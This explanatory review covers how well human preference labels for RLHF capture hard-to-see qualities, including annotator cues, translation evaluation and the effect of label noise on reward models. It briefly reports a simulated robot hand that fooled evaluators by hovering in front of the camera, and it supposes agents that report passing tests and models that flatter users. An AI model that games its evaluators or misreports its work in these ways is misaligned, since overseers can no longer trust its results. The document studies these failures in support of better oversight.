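# Human preference labels for properties that are hard to see: validity, interface design and re-annotation

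## What is a human preference label meant to measure?

A human preference label records which of two outputs of an AI system a person judged better. Developers collect thousands of these labels, train one model to predict them, and then train the AI system to produce outputs that the first model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is useful because it works for qualities nobody can write down as a formula, such as what makes a summary good. But it depends on whether the annotators, the people who judge the outputs, can tell which output has the quality. Some qualities are hard to see. For example, an answer can contain a false claim that reads well, and a robot can appear to finish a task that it failed outside the camera's view. The target property is the quality that the designers want a label to reflect. A cue is a visible feature, such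 as length or a confident tone, that annotators judge by instead.

### Two summarisation projects at OpenAI

Cues caused trouble in one of the early attempts to apply the method to a language model. In 2019 a team at OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters, to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes how annotators from the data company Scale AI read each text and picked the best of four candidate summaries. The team used 60,000 of these choices to train each of the main models. The instructions asked for summaries that were useful, accurate and understandable on their own, and told annotators to penalise any content that did not appear in the source, but did not mention copying.

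OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a summarization model, trained on human preferences, that copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Annotators preferred its output to human-written summaries in 96% of Reddit cases and 84% of news cases, and they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's output. The researchers disagreed, finding the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They attributed the difference to annotators wanting to work fast, which the rule "if the summary copies, then select it" allowed them to do.

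The rule made some sense, because copying was a good guide to accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying model was accurate in 26 of the Reddit cases and 29 of the news cases. A model that had learned from human-written summaries and paraphrased more was accurate in 8 and 19. But copying was a poor guide to whether a summary got the point across, so the labels captured only part of what the researchers wanted. The researchers inferred that annotators were in a hurry, and they offer this only as a possible explanation.

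The agreement figures loosely fit this explanation. With four options, two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. On Reddit posts, annotators agreed with each other 46% of the time and with the researchers 38% of the time, while the researchers agreed among themselves 61% of the time. (The 38% comes from the paper's appendix table, which lists every pairing. The main text gives 46% for agreement between researchers and annotators.) On an easier task, picking the happiest continuation of a story, annotators agreed more often with the researchers (44%) than with each other (38%). Annotators would produce this second pattern if they applied the researchers' criterion less consistently than the researchers did, and the Reddit pattern if they shared a criterion of their own. The margins of error are as large as five points, so this is only a hint.

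A year later the team tried again. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed annotators two summaries at a time and collected the labels in large batches. The 2019 project had needed labels back within about half an hour, which left little time for quality control. This time the researchers first did many comparisons themselves, then wrote instructions, trained the annotators, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept measuring how often the annotators agreed with them. Annotators also wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post, which revealed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, about 80 contractors did the work and were paid by the hour, so they didn't earn more by hurrying.

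Annotators now agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Those figures come from comparisons between outputs of a single model, which had the most researcher labels. Across the whole training set, the team estimated that annotators and researchers agreed 73% of the time. These figures can't be compared directly with the 38% from 2019, because chance agreement on a pair is 50%. The team had also moved to larger models and changed several other things, so the result does not isolate the effect of any one change in the labelling. Annotators still tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models drifted to the longest length the task allowed. After a correction for length, the share of comparisons in which annotators preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones fell from 70% to 65%.

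### From a choice to a trained model

Both projects used a pipeline that is still standard in outline. Developers sample two outputs for the same prompt, and an annotator picks one. A reward model learns from many such picks to score any output. The policy, the model the developers want to improve, then learns by trial and error to produce outputs with high scores.

The link between picks and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model, an equation for paired comparisons. Write r(A) for the score of output A and r(B) for the score of output B. The probability that a judge prefers A is then

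P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that A is chosen is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A leads by one point and about 88% if A leads by two. Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log P(chosen over rejected), which is 0.13 when the chosen output is two points ahead and 2.13 when it is two points behind. In the second case, training raises the chosen output's score relative to the rejected output's.

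The score r in this equation is whatever number best predicts the choice, so it reflects whatever drove the choice. The equation has no term for accuracy, quality or any other target property. Suppose every prompt has one long answer and one short one, and annotators choose the long one 88% of the time, regardless of the facts. The best-fitting scores then put long answers two points above short ones, whether they are true or false. If annotators always choose the long answer, widening the gap always reduces the penalty, so no finite gap fits best.

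Real annotators respond to several things at once, so r reflects a mixture of them. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models by asking annotators to make small edits that improved a summary. The larger model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of people preferred it. The model also nearly always gave a lower score to summaries in which the roles of the people in the story had been swapped. But when an improvement made the summary shorter, people still preferred it 76.4% of the time, while the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The preference for length had become part of r, and it was stronger there than in the human judges.

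In the last step, the policy's reward for giving output y to prompt x is the score r(x, y) minus a penalty that grows as the policy diverges from the model it started as. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. It does not distinguish good reasons for a high score from bad ones, because the annotators' judgments reach the policy only through r.

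A label is also relative. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. He adds that the mix of human and AI-generated preferences behind the latest models is not public. Training probably relies less on human labels than it did in 2020, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

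### Agreement and accuracy come apart

In measurement theory, validity is the degree to which labels reflect the target property. Reliability is the degree to which labels agree across annotators or occasions, whether or not they reflect that property.

Annotators can agree perfectly without measuring accuracy. Suppose there are 100 pairs of answers, each with one accurate and one inaccurate answer, and length is unrelated to accuracy, so the longer answer is the accurate one in 50 pairs. Two annotators who always pick the longer answer agree on all 100 pairs, so their reliability is perfect, but they are right on only 50, the same as chance. Two annotators who check the facts and make independent errors on 20 pairs each are right on 80, but they agree on only about 68. A project manager who chose annotators by agreement would therefore keep the less accurate two.

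Ghafouri and colleagues describe the same problem with the word "helpful". An annotator who always reads it as "informative" will give consistent answers if asked again next month, but to a different question from the one the designers had in mind. Consistency checks cannot catch this, so designers need other checks on validity.

The two pairs of annotators also make different kinds of error. The fact-checkers' errors are random, so a majority vote of three such people raises the share of right answers from 80% to about 90%, and a vote of five raises it to 94%. The error of the annotators who go by length is systematic. They all make the same mistakes, so their majority vote is still right on only half the pairs, however many of them vote.

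A reward model averages over random labeling errors because it fits one scoring rule to thousands of pairs. Suppose a preference would split 90 to 10 among careful judges, and annotators accidentally flip a fifth of their labels. The data then show a split of 74 to 26, so the reward model learns a smaller gap but still ranks the better answer first. This is probably why Stiennon and colleagues could collect mostly one label per comparison, even though a majority vote of three raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. They also found that keeping low-confidence labels worked better than discarding them. Averaging does not remove systematic errors. If annotators consistently favor a misleading cue, more data of the same kind only make the reward model learn that cue more exactly.

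Inconsistency does not prove that an annotator's errors are random. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful by 13 points on average, rather than scattering around the same average as everyone else. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

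Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could account for some of the link. The data also include no outside standard of harm that would show the steadier annotators to be right, and the paper leaves open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model. Still, the result is a reason not to treat all disagreement as noise that will cancel out.

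### Different values, or the same values and a poor view

Whether a label can be wrong depends on the annotator's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. They may provide independent evidence about facts, including moral and social ones. Or they may have their own authority, as representatives of the wider population, to decide what the system should do. Annotators in the first two roles can be mistaken, but an annotator with authority does not make a mistake by disagreeing with the designers.

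The 2020 summarisation project closely fits the idea that labels extend researchers' judgement. The team defined a good summary as one it would judge to be good, and hired annotators because it could not do all the comparisons itself. It could therefore test the labels' validity by checking whether annotators agreed with researchers. This test is less reliable for properties that are hard to see, because both groups can miss the same error and agree perfectly while being wrong. OpenAI also said that where people disagree about how a model should behave, researchers' labels are probably the wrong standard, and the people the technology affects should help to set it.

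Suppose a user asks about a medicine, and the designers want answers that give the correct dose and warn about side effects. One annotator finds such warnings patronising and picks the answer without one. Another wants what the designers want but doesn't know the correct dose, so he picks the answer that sounds more confident. If both then read the medicine's leaflet, he may well change his label, but she has no reason to change hers, because she wasn't missing any information and wants something different from the designers.

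Her disagreement raises the question of whose values should count, so a reward model that represents different groups of people might be the right response. His disagreement is a measurement failure, and the remedy is to improve the conditions in which he judges. Labels for hard-to-see properties have this second problem.

The 2019 summaries are a borderline case. Annotators had the full post on their screens, so they could have seen the weakness of a copied summary by reading closely, though this would have taken time. Some may have chosen copied summaries because they were in a hurry, and others because they liked copied sentences. We can't distinguish these reasons using the published choices, because both lead to choosing the same summary.

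Designers who suspect that their labels are poor can re-annotate the items, which means collecting any later round of human judgement on items that already have labels. In independent relabelling, the new annotator does not see the earlier label. In review-and-edit, the new annotator sees the earlier annotation and may keep, change, delete or add to it. Independent relabelling produces separate votes, which cancel random error, but a new annotator with the same screen and the same few minutes has the same reasons to pick the longer answer. Judgements in review-and-edit are not independent, but the second annotator can start from what the first one found.

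## Why are some properties hard to see, and what do annotators judge instead?

Whether a second look at a label helps depends on why the first annotator missed the target property. The relevant fact may not have been on the screen, for example because the camera pointed the wrong way, in which case extra time won't help. Or the fact may have been on the screen, but the annotator lacked the surrounding text, training or time to recognise it. An annotator who can't read Chinese, for example, won't be helped by a second camera view. Some properties belong to a model's behaviour over many conversations, so they don't appear in any single pair of outputs.

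### A robot hand in front of a camera

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of one- to two-second clips. They could choose either clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the team left the pair out. The team assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that occasional slips would not distort the reward model.

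OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a failure that neither provision could catch. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

The simulator held the exact positions of the hand and the object, but the contractor saw a flat picture from one angle. From that angle, a hand closed around an object looks much like a hand hovering in front of it. If s is the true state of the scene and d(s) is what the display shows of it, an annotator's choice can depend only on d(s). When two states s₁ and s₂ produce the same picture, so that d(s₁) = d(s₂), even a perfectly attentive annotator has to treat them alike. Suppose 100 clips look like successful grasps but 30 of them are fakes. An annotator who compares each one with an obvious miss will choose the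 apparent grasp every time, and so will credit 30 grasps that never happened. Hiring more annotators doesn't help, because they all see the same picture. The option to say "I can't compare these" doesn't help much either, because the picture gives the contractor no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators judge depth. In the notation above, the team changed d but kept the same evaluators and question. It did not publish how often the trick occurred or how many labels it affected, so the case shows only that this failure can happen.

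The same thing can happen with text. An AI agent that writes software may finish with a message that all its tests passed. If the annotator sees the message without the test log, the screen looks the same whether the tests passed, failed or never ran.

### Sentences without their document

The best controlled evidence on missing context comes from translation evaluation. The judgements were used to compare translation systems, not to train a reward model, but the task closely resembles preference labelling because a person reads two texts and picks the better one.

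In 2018 a team at Microsoft reported that its Chinese-to-English news translations were as good as those of professional translators, based on scores from bilingual crowd workers who judged one sentence at a time. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that judging isolated sentences hid a difference in quality. They took the same human and machine translations and asked eight professional translators, with almost 14 years of experience on average, to pick the better one or declare a tie. Each translator judged both single sentences and whole articles of about eight sentences. Four saw the Chinese source and chose the version that expressed its meaning more adequately. The other four saw only the English and chose the version that read better. To catch careless answers, the researchers scrambled the words of one option in some items.

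The translators who judged meaning showed no reliable preference on single sentences. Leaving out ties, they chose the human translation in 86 of 189 comparisons (46%). On whole articles, they chose it in 104 of 178 (58%). This 13-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points if every judgement is treated as independent, but the real margin is probably wider because only four people made the judgements. The translators who judged only the English preferred the human version in both conditions, and more often on whole articles (69%, against 62% on single sentences, again leaving out ties).

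In one of the articles, for example, the human translator called an app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout the six sentences, while the machine translation called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". The machine system translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep the name consistent. The evaluation also split the text into sentences, and a reader who sees only one sentence cannot notice that the name changes.

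Length could also explain the result. If human translations were slightly better in every sentence, the advantage would add up over an article and become easier to see, even without errors that cross sentence boundaries. Translators judging the meaning of single sentences slightly favoured the machine, which counts against this explanation, although a difference that small could be chance. Läubli and colleagues also looked at articles where sentence judgements were mixed but article judgements clearly favoured the human version, and they found errors of the kind they expected. Context did not remove all disagreement between the translators, whose agreement ranged only from 0.13 to 0.32 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

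### Knowledge the annotator lacks

Even when annotators are shown everything relevant, they must be able to interpret it. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) evaluated ten translations, some by machines and some by people, of each test set from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. The evaluation covered 1,418 passages translated from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English.

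Six professional translators per language pair marked errors in the passages, with the whole document in view, and gave each error a category and a severity. A major error usually cost 5 points and a minor one 1 point, up to 25 points per passage, so lower scores are better. A different group of six professionals and a group of crowd workers rated the same passages overall from 0 to 6. Comparing these last two groups is the best test of expertise, because both used the same scale and the same display, with the source text beside the translation. The comparison is imperfect because each passage received three professional ratings but only one crowd rating.

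The table gives some of the results for Chinese to English.

| Translation | Official WMT rank, of nine | Crowd workers' mark (0–6) | Professionals' mark (0–6) | Professionals' error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not ranked | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
| Human B | 9 | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 1 | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.03 |
| THUNLP (machine) | 8 | 5.11 | 3.98 | 5.34 |
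| Online-B (machine) | 5 | 4.83 | 3.89 | 5.85 |

Both groups of professionals ranked the two human translations above every machine translation. The crowd workers ranked THUNLP first and Human B seventh out of ten. Their marks also varied less. In the English-to-German set, their average marks ran from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ran from 3.32 to 5.16, a range four times as wide. The crowd workers gave good translations high marks, but they gave poor ones nearly the same marks.

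Human B came last in the official WMT ranking, which could have more than one cause. WMT's crowd workers lacked professional training, and for translations into English they compared each candidate with a reference English translation instead of the Chinese original. A good translation could therefore lose marks for differing from the reference.

The type of error also matters. In the published scores, accuracy errors account for about three quarters of the gap between the best human translation and the best machine translation, in both language pairs. All the raters were native speakers of the target language, so they could hear an awkward sentence, but finding an accuracy error means reading the source and noticing that the meaning has changed. A crowd worker with a weaker grasp of the source would therefore miss most of the gap. This is an inference from the scores, because the crowd workers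 gave only a mark and did not say which errors they had seen.

The two professional groups agreed closely. A better reason to trust them is that for every error, they marked the particular words and said what was wrong with them, so anyone who knows both languages can check each one.

The need for expertise can also grow as systems improve. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting crowd evaluation used older translation systems, so their conclusions may not hold for better ones. Anyone could spot the garbled sentences that older systems produced, but a newer system can write fluent sentences that mean the wrong thing, so the same annotators may become less accurate.

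### Too little time to check

An annotator may know how to check a claim but not have time to. Christiano and colleagues report that their contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. That is long enough to see whether a simulated robot does a backflip, but too short to verify a paragraph about drug interactions.

Text annotators get longer, but often not long enough to look anything up. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) paid people 3 dollars to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs of chatbot answers, with an average of 300 to 350 words to read per pair. At a wage of 12 dollars an hour, 3 dollars pays for 15 minutes, or 90 seconds per pair if the tutorial took no time. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 75 to 88 of those seconds to read everything once. The study was meant to record how people read, but the arithmetic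 would be similar for any project that pays this rate per item.

People also agree less about properties that take work to check. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowd workers to mark ten types of error in model outputs. Agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.94 on whether the model had refused to answer and 0.64 on whether it had made a factual error. The researchers attribute the difference to effort, since a refusal is obvious on reading, while identifying a false claim usually requires a search. Some of the difference may instead come from statements that are partly true.

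Even specialists miss errors on a first pass. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators reviewed their own earlier error annotations and marked new errors equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German.

Annotators who lack time and annotators who lack knowledge can produce identical labels, but the two problems need different fixes. A translator who missed an error can find it in a second reading, while an annotator who cannot read the source language can study the passage for hours and still miss it.

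### Patterns across many outputs

Some properties, such as calibration, do not exist in a single output. Calibration is the match between how sure a model claims to be and how often it is right. Suppose a model says it is 90% sure of each answer but is right only 70% of the time. An annotator who sees one of its correct answers has no reason to mark it down. Ten answers would not reliably expose the problem either, because a model with 70% accuracy gets at least nine out of ten right about 15% of the time. The gap between 70 and 90 correct would be hard to miss with 100 answers, but a preference label covers only one pair.

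Flattery is hard to see for a similar reason. A model might tell every user that their political opinion is well founded. Each answer may be polite and reasonable, and the fault appears only when someone compares the answers given to users with opposite opinions. More expertise would not help an annotator who sees only one conversation, because the evidence is in the others.

Researchers find such patterns by pooling results. Hosking and colleagues, for instance, averaged ratings over many outputs and found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. An annotator comparing two answers could not have seen this. Designers who care about such a property need to measure it over a set of outputs, because the usual annotation task does not include a question about it.

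### When a side-by-side view helps

Preference labelling already aids judgement in one way, by showing the annotator two outputs together. The psychologist Christopher Hsee explained why this can matter in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996). He asked people to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one (24 dollars against 20), but people who saw both offered more for the larger one (27 dollars against 19).

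Hsee's explanation is that buyers care about the number of entries but find it hard to judge on its own. Most people don't know whether 10,000 is a lot for a music dictionary, so they give the number little weight and go by the cover, which anyone can assess. When they see the same dictionary next to one with 20,000 entries, they can tell that it has fewer, and they give the number more weight. The hypothesis therefore predicts that an attribute people find hard to judge on its own will count for more in a comparison than in separate evaluation, provided the comparison makes it easy to judge.

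In Hsee's experiment, the description gave the number of entries, and buyers lacked only a standard to compare it with. A chatbot's answer doesn't come with an accuracy score, so a second answer helps only when the difference between the two exposes the problem. If one answer recommends 50 milligrams of a medicine and the other 500, the annotator learns that at least one must be wrong, though not which, and knows to look up a dose they might not have questioned in a single answer.

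If both answers recommend 500 milligrams and both are wrong, comparing them won't reveal the error and may even reassure the annotator. How often this happens depends on whether the model repeats its mistakes. Suppose 30% of its answers give a wrong dose, and all the wrong answers to a given question give the same one. If the errors fall at random, the two answers will disagree in 42% of pairs, which can alert the annotator, and both will be wrong in 9%. If the model always errs on the same 30% of questions and never on the others, both answers will be wrong in 30% of pairs and they will never disagree, so comparing them won't expose any of the errors.

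Two of the experiments already described show this limit. The translators in Läubli's study saw the human and machine versions side by side even when they judged single sentences, but this didn't help because neither sentence contained the evidence. With whole articles on the screen, a reader could see that one version used the same name throughout while the other used three different ones. The crowd workers in Hosking's study also saw outputs two at a time, and they still overlooked factual errors.

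In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) generalise this limit. They call a feature a measurable preference only if it varies between the two outputs in a pair. If both answers always share a feature, the labels can't show what annotators think of it, however skilled the annotators are. They compared two datasets whose collectors had given annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. In PRISM, which sampled answers from 21 different models, the answers differed mainly in tone, style and willingness to engage. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote four deliberately varied answers, they differed more in content, such as whether they discussed the environment or social justice. The choice of outputs therefore partly determined what the labels could measure.

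A side-by-side view may also lead annotators to give more weight to the wrong attribute. Few people could say whether 140 words is long for an answer about beef patties, but anyone can see that it is longer than the 60-word answer next to it. By Hsee's reasoning, comparison should therefore increase the weight given to length as well. The effect on validity then depends on whether the target property or a cue such as length becomes easier to judge. Riley and colleagues note that marking errors in two translations side by side has made ratings more consistent, but this alone doesn't show that the ratings are more valid.

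### A confident tone

When annotators can't see the target property, they still have to choose, and a confident tone is one of the cues they use. Hosking and colleagues tested this by giving language models style instructions that the annotators couldn't see. One instruction asked for an authoritative and persuasive output, as if from an expert, and another for a cautious and uncertain one, as if the model didn't know the subject. Two more asked for complex or very simple language. One group of crowd workers rated overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each output was. The 1,500 outputs included summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

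The instructions might have changed the real number of errors as well as the tone, so the three researchers marked errors themselves in 300 examples for each error type. They subtracted the error rates they found from the crowd's. Overall, the crowd workers found too few factual errors and too few places where an answer distorted information in the request. They missed more of both in assertive answers and fewer in hesitant ones.

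Crowd workers even got the direction of one comparison wrong. They marked more factual errors in the hesitant answers than in answers written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers noticed that the hesitant answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, which left less to get wrong. Refusals don't explain the result, although the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers left refusals out of this analysis, and including them did not change the conclusions much.

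The weak point in the design is that the researchers' own marks serve as the standard. They knew what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased. The real effect is smaller than the one they measured if they were unconsciously harder on assertive answers, and larger if a confident tone misled them too. An outside fact-check of the same outputs would show whether the measured effect is too large or too small.

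The crowd workers' estimates of factual errors hardly changed with the complexity of the language, although the researchers' own marks showed that the complex answers contained fewer such errors.

Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall ratings (0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This doesn't show that an assertive tone caused the higher ratings, because better answers may also sound more assertive. The evidence on missed errors is stronger because it comes from a change the researchers made themselves.

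In a separate part of the study, one group marked errors in 900 outputs and another group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and distortions of the request lowered it much less. However, the regression included only the factual errors that the first group noticed, and that group agreed least about this type of error. A regression underestimates the weight of a property that people record unreliably. Some of the gap may therefore exist because people missed factual errors, and some because they noticed them but minded them less than refusals.

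Annotators' general impression of an answer also affects how they judge its particular properties. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that the model had written for a different request. Annotators rated it lower in over 97% of cases. But they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though there was no reason to expect it to be either, and the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people decide early that an answer is bad and then find faults to support that view. If so, annotators' ratings of accuracy may still reflect their general impression, even when accuracy is a separate question.

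### Formatting, directness and length

Hosking's team chose in advance which cues to study, whereas Movva and colleagues developed a method for discovering them and applied it to seven preference datasets. Their program converts each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracts one list from the other, and breaks the difference into a small set of recurring features. A language model then describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Finally, the method estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when the difference in word count stays the same.

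Formatting has among the largest and most consistent effects on which answer people prefer. On LMArena, a website where users vote between answers from two models, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points. The method holds word count constant, so formatted answers did not win simply by being longer.

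Confidence had mixed effects. In HH-RLHF, a widely used set of conversations collected by Anthropic, an answer that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question was 14 points less likely to win. On Reddit, whose votes also serve as preference data, a definitive, unqualified answer gained 8 points. But in PRISM, where people discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, an answer that asserted a firm opinion instead of staying neutral lost 8 points, and one that declined to express any view lost 14. In Community Alignment, making the answer depend on the user's circumstances changed its chance of winning by only 1 point. Annotators seem to like confidence when they want information and dislike it when they are discussing contested values. This fits Hosking's results, since those came from summaries, product descriptions and instructions.

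These figures alone don't show that the labels are wrong. A list is easier to follow than a dense paragraph, so someone who prefers it may be judging what the designers wanted. Others prefer paragraphs, including an estimated 18% of Community Alignment's annotators, according to the researchers. Formatting misleads annotators when they are supposed to judge accuracy but choose a false answer because its layout is tidy.

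The study can't show how often that happens. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming, because correctness might dominate those choices and their method would probably not detect it. Their results are also correlations, which can mislead. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the users had asked, so the result may not mean that annotators dislike environmental concern.

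Length is such a well-known cue that recent work tends to correct for it instead of measuring its effect again. Movva and colleagues held length constant in all their main results, and report that features resembling length appear among the preferences when they don't control for it. The five-point effect of length in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project is therefore still a useful guide, although it comes from one task and an old model.

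Evidence from outside annotation suggests that careful argument does not help answers win public votes. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.17 million answers on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, ranking each answer by votes only against other answers to the same question. Votes rose with emotional appeal and memorable expression, and had a weak negative relationship with explicit reasoning. People vote on these sites for entertainment and solidarity as well as for quality, and nobody asks them to judge accuracy, so the result applies to preference data mainly when developers build it from public votes.

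### Answers that annotators don't finish

All of this evidence comes from annotators' choices, so we can only infer what they noticed. de Langis and colleagues recorded what annotators looked at by blurring all the text and having them move the mouse over the words to reveal them. Earlier psychology studies had found that such mouse movements track eye movements well. The team recruited 300 people to judge 1,000 pairs from the "helpful" part of HH-RLHF, with three people judging each pair, and told them to read both answers carefully.

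Many of the annotators did not read answers to the end. They rarely skipped words near the beginning of an answer but skipped more as it went on. They skipped significantly more words in the answer they rejected than in the one they chose, about 22 on average compared with 16. They reread something in just over half of the trials. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials and to the rejected one in 25%, which looks more like confirming a choice than testing it.

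These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Uncovering blurred text is slower than normal reading, as some participants in a pilot study complained, and this gives people a reason to stop early. Readers also pass quickly over words like "the", so nobody would reach 100% on this measure. The direction of cause is also uncertain. People may have stopped because they had already seen a serious fault, which would be sensible, or they may have rejected an answer partly because they never reached its best part.

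Skipping had no visible effect on agreement. Pairs of annotators who chose the same answer had covered 58% of the words on average, and pairs who disagreed had covered 57%. The researchers conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm annotation quality. But the study had no independent check on which answer was more accurate, so it could not detect errors that everyone had skipped. If three annotators all stop reading two thirds of the way through, they will all miss a false claim in the last sentence, and their labels can still match.

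## How far do faulty labels carry into reward models and trained policies?

Reward models average out random labelling errors but learn systematic ones. This doesn't settle how much damage either kind does in practice. To find out, some researchers have added errors to a dataset and measured the effect. Others have trained a policy on human feedback and checked whether its answers became more accurate or only more convincing.

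### Random swaps and the reward model

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that people often fail to notice when an experimenter swaps their choices. Wu then added errors to the HH-RLHF preference data by exchanging the chosen and rejected answers in a random 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs, and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels. Wu measured accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer scored higher, and the reward margin, the average difference between the chosen answer's score and the rejected answer's.

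The margin shrank much faster than the accuracy. Wu fitted a curve to the results and estimated that the smaller model lost half its margin when 16.3% of the labels were swapped, and the larger one when 32.6% were. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance level.

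The Bradley-Terry equation explains most of this. Flipping a fifth of the labels turns a 90 to 10 split into 74 to 26, which cuts the better answer's lead in reward from 2.2 points to 1.0. Accuracy doesn't change, because it depends only on which answer scores higher.

The same equation casts some doubt on the larger model's figure of 32.6%. A reward model that fitted the noisy choices exactly would lose at least half its margin once a quarter of the labels were wrong. The figure must therefore partly reflect how closely the larger model fitted its data, or the shape of Wu's curve, which had no data points between 30 and 50%.

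A common reply to worries about label quality is that reward models tolerate a lot of noise, and results like these support it. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that performance holds until 30 to 40% of the labels are wrong. At 30%, the models kept at least 88% of their best accuracy in 14 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. The models became less certain, with predicted probabilities moving towards 50%, but their rankings mostly did not reverse.

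The worst case was a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, which kept 79% of its accuracy. With that loss, a model that had been right on 70% of pairs would be right on about 55%, close to the 50% it would get by guessing.

### Errors in close pairs

The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. Keeping the rate at 30%, Wu swapped the labels on either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Swapping the clearest pairs left the signal largely intact in both models, while swapping the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. Compared with the model trained on unswapped labels, the smaller model ranked 23% of test pairs differently when the clearest pairs were swapped and 40% when the closest were. Training on pure noise changed 44%. Wu suggests that close pairs contribute a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns.

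This could be a problem for hard-to-see properties, since annotators presumably make more mistakes when two answers look equally good. However, Wu's experiment doesn't cover hidden errors in pairs that the reward model scores far apart. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour long, tidy answers will score a false answer well above an accurate one if the false answer is longer and tidier.

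### From the reward model to the policy

Developers care about reward models mainly because of the policies they produce. Wu tested a simple method called best-of-N, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 answers, let each reward model choose among up to 64 of them, and graded the choices with a clean reward model, trained on unswapped labels. When the clean model also made the choices, they scored 0.335 points higher than a random answer. The gain shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and was about zero at 50%.

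The zero is expected, because a reward model can't learn the annotators' preferences from labels that contain no information about them. Every reward model's own score for its chosen answer still rose with N, even at 50%. This is also expected, since adding candidates to a list never lowers the highest score on it, so a developer who tracked only that score would see steady improvement even from a reward model that had learned nothing.

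Wu's grader was also trained on HH-RLHF labels, so if those labels favour long answers over accurate ones, the grader does too. The experiment can therefore measure the harm from added swaps but not from errors already in the labels. The clean model's scores had a correlation of 0.16 with length. After training on 50% swaps, the scores were nearly equal, but their rank correlation with length was still 0.39. The model can't have learned this from the labels, so a reward model may favour length even when the labels don't.

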